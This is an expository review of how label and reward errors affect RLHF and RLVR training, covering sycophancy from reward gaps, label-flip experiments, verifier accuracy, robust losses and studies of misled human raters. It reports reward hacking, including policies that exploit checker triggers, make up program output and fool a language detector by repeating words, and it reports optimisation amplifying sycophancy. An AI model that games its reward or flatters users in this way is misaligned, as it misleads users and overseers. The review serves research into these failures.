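The mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections. If it is positive, weak optimisation (small enough β) increases agreement. Stronger optimisation can reverse this. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. The gap is +0.95, and agreement rises at β = 1. At β = 2, agreement falls because the rare high-scoring corrections are weighted so heavily.

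### Why a majority preference for agreement is not enough

To connect the reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, each of these log-odds is a difference between two scores, so B equals the mean reward gap.

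The gap can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement, because log-odds also reflect how lopsided each preference is. Suppose that in 80% of mixed pairs, 65% of raters prefer the agreeing response. In the other 20%, the agreeing response is so bad that only 5% prefer it. Agreement wins 53% of all comparisons, but B is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

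In practice, that negative gap would do little to stop optimisation from increasing agreement. If all corrections score 0, then four-fifths of the agreeing responses score 0.62 and the rest score −2.94. Optimisation can drop the low-scoring ones and keep the others. Under the reinforcement learning formula, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. If the starting model agrees half the time, best-of-2 raises agreement to 65%. The mean gap predicts the change in agreement only under very gentle optimisation, so developers who optimise harder need to look at the best-scoring responses of each kind.

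B and the gap also differ when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They prove that the gap is still guaranteed to be positive if B is positive and large enough compared with the fitting error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, the guarantee requires B to exceed 0.22.

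They also conjecture that the bias may arise because raters like a supportive tone or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, so using separate raters should reduce it. This would work well for personal misconceptions, but a new rater would probably share a misconception that most people hold.

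### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions with a user's doubt or wrong guess added. For each prompt, they had a language model generate 128 responses, with instructions to support the user's position in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

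They then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, but the test does show that a gap measured on responses written on instruction carries over to another model's ordinary responses. The second model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

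The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the drift. An instruction to support the user changes a response's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional intensity, so part of the gap may come from a preference for encouraging language. The reward models were also fairly small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters). On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models generally scored corrections higher, so optimising against them should make answers to those prompts more truthful.

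### A penalty for agreement

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = r − λ·A, with λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

In the example where agreeing responses score 1.5 and corrections score 1, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model does, the policy trained with this penalty stays closest to the ordinary trained policy. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group of responses, and it doesn't make the policy any less sycophantic than the starting model. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, so they also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

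The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The detector could be an AI judge, a small classifier, or a probe on the language model's internal activations. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often only hint at what they believe, and a response can subtly endorse a belief through its choice of facts. A policy trained to score well may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

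The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so besides detecting agreement, someone has to decide which beliefs are false. For common misconceptions, the people who decide may share the error. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### When the assumed model of the rater is wrong

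A policy can also end up worse than chance when the labels are good. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of short clips from a game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and every move costs a little, usually a dollar for fuel. After a training session, people chose which clip in each pair was better. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people.

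To turn these choices into a reward function, a developer has to assume how people made them. The usual assumption in 2022 was that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which here is the money the van earns during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible ones. The two measures can rank clips differently. For example, a van about to hit a wall may have a higher partial return than one that has just escaped a crash but paid for a scrape, even if the first van's moves were worse.

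A reward function was fitted to the same 1,437 human preferences under each assumption, and the best policy for each reward function was computed. On a scale where a policy that moves at random scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the policy from the regret assumption scored 0.999 and the policy from the partial-return assumption scored −12.7.

The failure came from a constant in the per-move reward that the partial-return model cannot determine. If every move earned 2 dollars more, each three-move clip in a pair would gain 6 dollars, and the predicted preference would stay the same. The preferences therefore fit a reward of −1 per move and a reward of +1 per move equally well. The van should finish quickly if the reward is −1, but if it is +1, the van should avoid the destination and drive around forever, losing real money with every move. A van that moves at random, by contrast, eventually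 ends its trip by accident.

Knox and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing the data. They collected further preferences, some with clips in which the trip ends early, and set the reward after a trip ends to zero. This determines the missing number. With all 1,812 preferences, both assumptions led to nearly optimal policies. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the partial-return score fell back to −12.7.

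Given the true rewards, the partial-return assumption predicted people's choices with an average loss of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the regret assumption and 0.69 for coin flips. An assumption that predicts raters better than chance can therefore still produce a policy far worse than random.

This failure could arise for an AI agent that receives a score at every step and can influence how many steps it takes. It does not arise when a chatbot gets one score per response, because adding a constant to every score then changes nothing.

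*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters may also judge an action by what they expect to happen next. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. If raters overestimate the skill of the system being trained, they will prefer the cliff road, and the system may learn to take it and fall off.

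Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss from a rater's mistaken beliefs in a simplified setting with single-step clips and no random error. If the rater's belief about the value of one action in one situation is off by δ, the policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times δ. In an experiment, they also changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the agent's abilities. A misleading description in the instructions could therefore push a whole panel towards the same mistake, even if every rater works alone.

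## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Few pairs in an ordinary preference dataset have reference answers, so nobody knows exactly how many of the labels are wrong. Researchers therefore add known amounts of error to existing labels and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. Most flip labels at random, which is easy to do and to analyse. A few add errors that follow a pattern, and their results are very different.

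### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose a share e of the labels are wrong, and a researcher picks a share p of all the labels at random and flips them. A label is now right if it was right and the researcher left it alone, or if it was wrong and the researcher flipped it:

label accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − p) + e·p

Call the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones the signal. It starts at 1 − 2e, and after the flips it is

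signal = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2p)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong at the start, the signal is 0.5. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the signal to 0.3 and label accuracy to 65%. Flipping half of them lowers the signal to zero, whatever the original error rate, because each label is then equally likely to be right or wrong. Flipping 80% gives a signal of −0.3 and a label accuracy of 35%.

The random error in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of labels needed to detect a signal grows as 1/signal². Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies that number by about 6, and flipping 45% multiplies it by 100.

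The formula also holds within any group of pairs, which limits what random flips can reveal about shared errors. In the confident-tone example, raters picked the better response in 92% of ordinary pairs and 38% of conflict pairs. After 30% random flips, these figures become 67% and 45%. Any flip rate below 50% moves both figures towards 50% but never past it. A reward model with enough data will therefore rank the pairs as it did before and still get the conflict pairs wrong.

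The gaps between the reward model's scores do shrink. For an ordinary pair in this example, the gap that fits the labels falls from 2.5 to 0.7. Random flips should therefore make a reward model much less confident before they make it much less accurate.

### Early experiments

The digit experiments that Simplicia cited come from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). The researchers kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Some random labels are correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random.

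The networks needed much more data to manage this, and the increase fits the inverse-square rule well. With ten random labels for each correct one, they needed 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 labels in total, to reach 90% accuracy. With fifty, they needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. The signal fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so the rule predicts about a 21-fold increase in the total, close to the actual 23-fold increase.

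Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels with some structure. Using 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they made one wrong digit more and more common, until it appeared as often as the right digit. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were nearly tied, so training succeeded as long as the right label stayed the most common, even by a small margin. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one.

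Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so the same condition requires a label accuracy above 50%, and it has to hold among the conflict pairs themselves. The digit experiments had no counterpart to conflict pairs, because their wrong labels depended on no feature of the image except which digit it showed. Labeling every 4 with thick strokes as a 9 would be a closer analogue.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but did not reverse, as expected when fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

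Those percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 50%. If the peak is 70%, a model that guesses retains 71% of it, and one that retains 78.9% has an accuracy of only 55%. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic's raters judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF contained more errors to begin with. The formula is consistent with this, since the same flips leave a weaker signal when e is larger.

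### What accuracy fails to register

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first ran a separate experiment in which raters seldom noticed that someone had swapped their choices. Wu then trained two reward models, based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. Wu repeated each run with several random seeds and tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

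Accuracy barely changed when few labels were flipped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where it was no better than chance. The reward margin, the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, fell much sooner. It halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

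The arithmetic explains only part of this. If a model's scores matched the label frequencies exactly, its margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, or sooner if the initial gaps were large. The smaller model's results are consistent with that, but the larger model's margin persisted to higher flip rates. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, although two models are too few to show a trend.

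HH-RLHF also contained wrong labels before anyone flipped any. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on about 63% of pairs, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. That estimate may be too low. If researchers and raters were equally accurate and erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. Flipping 16.3% of the labels would then bring the share of wrong labels to about a third, compared with about a quarter on Wu's estimate.

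Comparing the suspect reward model with one trained on clean labels could reveal the damage. Comparing groups of five models revealed it even when only 10% of labels were flipped. But a developer with a real dataset has no clean version of it, and accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check, would hardly change.

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the weaker reward models also led to worse responses. Another language model generated up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A corrupted reward model picked one response per prompt, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored it. When the model trained on unflipped labels also picked the responses, selection raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as flips increased. At 50% flips, the corrupted model's scores still tended to rise with response length, but selection did no better than picking at random.

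As N grew, every corrupted model gave higher scores to the responses it chose. This doesn't indicate improvement, because the highest of 64 scores will normally be above the highest of 8 even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

The judge in this experiment was trained on labels from the same raters as the models it judged, so it probably picked up any bias those raters shared. The experiment therefore measures how much of the raters' preferences is lost when labels are flipped at random, but not whether following those preferences made the responses better.

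### The same number of flips in different places

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the easy pairs, with the widest score gaps, or the hard pairs, with the narrowest. Flipping the easy pairs left the signal largely intact, but flipping the hard ones nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed its ranking of 23% of test pairs after the easy flips and 40% after the hard flips. With random flips, it reversed 20% when 30% of the labels were flipped and 44% when half were.

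This result is surprising because the clear-cut pairs all keep their original labels when the hard pairs are wrong, and one would expect the model to learn the right ranking from them. The labels on nearly tied pairs should also carry little information even before they are flipped. The experiment shows that the number of flips alone doesn't predict the damage, but we would need a replication to be confident about which pairs matter most.

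If hard pairs do matter most, that is a problem for human labels, because people make more mistakes on close comparisons. But the targeted flips differ from a shared human error in that nobody chose them for a feature such as length or tone. The best evidence from experiments where the error does have a simple, learnable feature comes from a neighbouring field.

### Automatic checkers and Youden's J

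For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is convenient for studying errors because a researcher can start with a nearly perfect checker, add mistakes, and still measure how often the policy is correct.

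A checker can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, combines the two:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores the response, however often it accepts. If J is negative, the checker rewards wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. If the checker misjudges a share e of the correct responses and the same share of the wrong ones, J is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, the same quantity as the signal in preference labels.

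Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to a policy under a common training method. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. A correct response earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so J is the average advantage of being correct. If p is the probability that the policy writes a wrong response, then in the simplest version of the model it changes at the rate

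dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in the formula except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong responses die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. A smaller positive J makes learning slower without changing where it ends. The formula also shows that a policy that never solves a problem (p = 1) cannot start learning to, even with a perfect checker.

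Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, randomly changing the verdicts of an accurate checker. The model solved 12.8% of the problems before training. They trained it for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
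| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The threshold matched the theory's prediction, and performance dropped steeply below it. At J = 0, the policy's performance stayed roughly where it began. At J = −0.1, a slight tendency to reward wrong solutions made the policy lose nearly all its ability, though the true J may have been somewhat lower because responses that ran too long counted as failures. At J = 0.3, accepting wrong solutions harmed the policy more than rejecting correct ones.

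The runs were too short to confirm that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, and it may not in practice. Rad and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. When they add it to the theory, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. It ends up better than the starting model if J is positive and worse if J is negative, and the final improvement is smaller when J is positive but small.

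### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In those experiments, the checker's mistakes depended only on whether a response was correct, so the policy could do nothing to attract them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared mistakes of this kind with systematic ones. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, to add and subtract decimal numbers. In some runs, the checker made random mistakes. In others, it accepted any response with a certain trigger, such as a particular word, accepted any answer close enough to the right one, or rejected correct answers in a certain format.

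| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors added | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of ordinary solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
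| Accepts any response with a word typical of a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Each figure is the share of new problems that a trained model solved on the first attempt. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% under the same sampling settings.

Random errors and wrongly rejected formats mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended well below its clean result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Wrongly accepting responses that contained a trigger did lasting damage. In the plateau cases, the policy soon learned to earn a reward with almost every response. Each update depends on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so when every response gets a 1, the policy stops learning and keeps the skill it has acquired by then.

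The collapse happened because the policy adopted the way of answering that usually came with the trigger word, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise sound solution. In this case, that meant writing some code and making up the output. The checker rewarded these answers, so the policy stopped calculating.

Egashira and colleagues measure this danger by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the starting model's responses containing the trigger would score under a perfect checker. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Among phrases with a negative one, common phrases led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to fade away harmlessly. For example, two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the one that appeared in 13% of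 the starting model's responses brought the final reward down to 0.02, while the one that appeared in 6% left it at 0.89. Similarly, in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, optimisation amplifies a behaviour slowly if the starting model rarely shows it.

The checker's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the result. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. This checker initially made fewer mistakes, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English, including nearly all correct answers at first. This only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector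 by repeating words.

When the most harmful trigger worked only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and when it worked half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Correct answers always earned the reward, so relying on an unreliable trigger earned less on average. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required it at every second step.

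These errors were artificial, and the policies could find them easily. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested naturally occurring errors. A popular collection of programming tasks has only about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests and another with about a hundred stricter tests per task, keeping everything else the same.

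The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse, and the preplanned analysis could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, but the share of such programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. The likely reason is that each flaw in the tests was specific to one task, so exploiting it taught the policy nothing it could use on another. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and most runs lasted 400 steps, so a more capable policy might still find something to exploit.

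### What 58 studies have in common

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error affects training more than the error rate. Random errors usually just slow the policy's learning. If the reward wrongly accepts responses that the policy can learn to produce, training plateaus or collapses. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit tend to do limited or gradual damage.

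This distinction explains why some results seem to conflict. One study they review found that a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another study, which found noisy data destructive, used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. This noise lowered scores by 9.8 points on average when every reference answer was wrong.

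The synthesis also contains warnings against relying on J or accuracy alone. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although at J = 0.4 learning should only have slowed. In one comparison of AI judges, those with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. On balanced data, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, so random errors would not explain the decline. The judges probably made mistakes that the policy could learn to trigger.

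Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, and results from other model families sometimes differ.

### Losses that correct for wrong labels

If errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, a change to the loss can cancel them on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same correction works for training a reward model. Let ε be the share of flipped labels, which has to be below one half. The developer replaces the ordinary loss L with

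corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label flipped)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let L be the loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε, the given label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε, it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the L′ terms and leaves (1 − 2ε)L. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L, the loss on clean labels.

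The correction does not restore lost information, and Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the number of pairs needed still grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so data with 40% flips needs about 25 times as many pairs as clean data. With enough pairs, the correction can work well. In one experiment, they flipped 40% of the labels and trained a model to write positive film reviews. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and corrected DPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

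This success depends on every label having the same chance of being wrong. In the confident-tone example, about 19% of all labels are wrong, but 62% of the labels on conflict pairs are wrong. A developer who sets ε to 19% would train the reward model as if 31% of raters had picked the better response in conflict pairs, when 38% did. The correction strengthens the majority preference in every group of pairs, including groups where the majority is wrong.

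Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own offset δ:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)

The loss includes a penalty of λ·|δ|, so the offset stays at zero unless a label is hard to explain. The best value for each pair is

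δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0)

With λ = 0.5, for example, the logarithm is zero, and the offset applies to exactly those labels that contradict the current scores. The offset grows with the size of the contradiction, which limits how far any single label can move the scores.

Bukharin and colleagues applied R3M to two human preference datasets without adding any errors. It flagged 1.2% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. Claude 3 preferred the resulting policies to their starting model 64.1% and 62.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. It also disagreed with the flagged labels more often than with the others, which suggests that R3M was finding real mistakes or at least unusual judgements.

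In simulated robot tasks, R3M even helped somewhat against one systematic error, in which simulated raters gave too much weight to the end of each clip. R3M improved the average result in all nine settings, by 0.01 to 0.22 on a scale where training with the true reward scores 1. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The theory behind R3M requires the fraction of wrong labels to shrink as the dataset grows. An error that raters share affects the same fraction of pairs however large the dataset is. If 62% of the labels on conflict pairs favour the confident but worse response, a reward model will learn to score confidence highly. R3M will then treat the correct 38% as outliers because they contradict the model's scores.

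A third approach lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates that chance from the content of the pair and the relation between the two responses. This is closer to how people make mistakes, but the method still assumes that raters' underlying preferences are sound and that errors come from outside causes such as distraction or tampering. It would treat a sincere preference for the worse response as part of the underlying preference rather than as an error.

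Corrections have shown similar limits in tests on automatic rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that one correction failed on a model's own wrong answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. No method in the synthesis handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

### How far the checker results apply to human preferences

A checker scores every new response during training, whereas raters usually label a fixed set of pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the new responses. The policy's training therefore depends on the reward model's J, which can be quite different from the labels' J. If raters are right 55% of the time and all their errors are random, the labels have a J of only 0.1, but a reward model trained on enough of them could rank nearly every pair correctly. If the errors follow a pattern, the reward model can be worse than its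 labels, as in the confident-tone example.

J can also fall during training, as the policy learns to write more of the responses that the reward model overrates. This happened with the triggers in the arithmetic experiments, where the checker's false positive rate rose from a low level to nearly 100% in some runs.

Shared human errors could be worse in one respect than those Egashira and colleagues studied. Their checker gave a wrong answer with a trigger the same reward as a correct answer, so the policy lost no reward by answering correctly. On conflict pairs, raters prefer the worse response, and a reward model that learns this preference scores the better response lower. The theory then predicts active unlearning, whereas the checker's errors might have caused only a plateau.

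In another respect, human errors could be milder. The flaws in Zhang's programming tests were persistent, but each was specific to one task, and the policy learned nothing general from them. Raters make errors of this type when they miss unrelated facts in unrelated prompts, but if they reward length or a confident tone, their errors carry over from one prompt to the next. The checker experiments suggest that errors that carry over are much more dangerous at the same error rate, but they cannot show how common each type is among people.

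*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated raters in robot control tasks whose mistakes depended on features of the clips they compared. Existing methods for removing label errors had difficulty detecting these mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that in some settings, a leading noise-robust method did worse than a method with no error removal.

Researchers could easily run a similar experiment with language models. They would take pairs with reference answers, flip labels only where the worse response is longer, and compare the result with that of flipping the same number of labels at random. Varying the fraction of those pairs that are flipped would show whether the damage jumps once most of their labels are wrong, as the theory predicts.

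## Studies of human raters: which mistakes they share

To find out which errors people make, and whether different people make the same ones, researchers have to show raters questions or responses with known faults. They can't learn this by flipping labels on purpose, because they then choose the errors themselves. If raters are right less than 50% of the time on an item, extra labels tend to make the majority label worse. A strong bias can still leave accuracy above 50%. Raters can also be inconsistent, which is a milder problem.

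### Questions that most people get wrong

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, a trade news site, McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students got this right.

The mistake comes from assuming that a state's biggest city is its capital. Risk Frontiers, a risk-modelling firm, points out that every question in the survey named the state's most populous city, so people who make this assumption will be wrong about most states, and about the same ones. Length or a confident tone might mislead raters in a similar way. Prelec and colleagues used these questions to test a method for recovering the right answer when the majority is wrong, so the results don't show how often majorities are wrong in general.

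*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) found that confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on questions that most people get right, but negatively correlated on questions that most people get wrong. Giving confident raters more weight would therefore help only on the first kind of question. Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how widely other people share an answer, and widely shared answers are usually, but not always, correct. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in perceptual judgements.

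Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, put people into simulated pairs and took the more confident person's answer. This was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but it lowered accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. A developer who keeps only the pairs where raters expressed a strong preference may have the same problem, but this is a guess because Koriat's participants were not comparing AI responses.

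### Confident and detailed errors

Tone alone can mislead people who rate AI responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific then marked the responses for factual errors and other faults. Because a change of tone might also change the actual number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

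| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found at most about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% of those in authoritative ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction. The increase they found, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be partly chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for authoritative responses is much too large to be explained by chance.

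Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. Combining several judgements of each response by taking the most common one probably hid some errors too, because an error that only one rater in four noticed was not counted in the crowd's figure.

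The crowd's verdict was right on less than a tenth of the authoritative responses that contained an error. A rater who approved everything would get all of these wrong and still have a Youden's J of zero, the same as a coin flip, so this figure alone doesn't show that the crowd did worse than chance. The reversed ranking is more worrying, because a developer who relied on the crowd's marks to decide which tone was more accurate would have picked the wrong one.

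A separate group rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run either way, since good responses may also seem assertive.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put errors into answers for raters to compare. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. 377 American crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and twenty experts made another 200. The experts counted as such because they had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, not because they knew the topics.

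Wu and Aji summarised the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. An answer rated g points above another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. Five of the twelve kinds are enough to show the pattern:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
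| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

In the crowdworkers' ratings, a long answer with major errors scores 55 points above a short correct one, which implies that the wrong answer should win 58% of the time. Crowdworkers were therefore right about 42% of the time on these pairs, which is below chance. They chose at close to chance between a long answer with major errors and an ungrammatical correct one. The experts' ratings favour the correct answer in both cases, by 69% to 31% and 78% to 22%, though each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

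Raters who choose the longer answer might be accepting some errors in exchange for more detail. That could be reasonable if the error is minor, and the experts also ranked a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one. But that trade-off doesn't explain why crowdworkers tolerated major errors. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, crowdworkers barely distinguished short correct answers (rated 963) from short answers with major errors (rated 955), although neither was more detailed. Most likely they didn't notice the errors, or didn't check, and then chose by length.

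People who compare models for their own purposes also tend to pick longer responses. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people judge two models' answers to their own prompts. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The researchers did not check whether the winning responses were correct, so these associations could reflect a bias but can't be used to estimate the users' accuracy.

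### Agreement with the user

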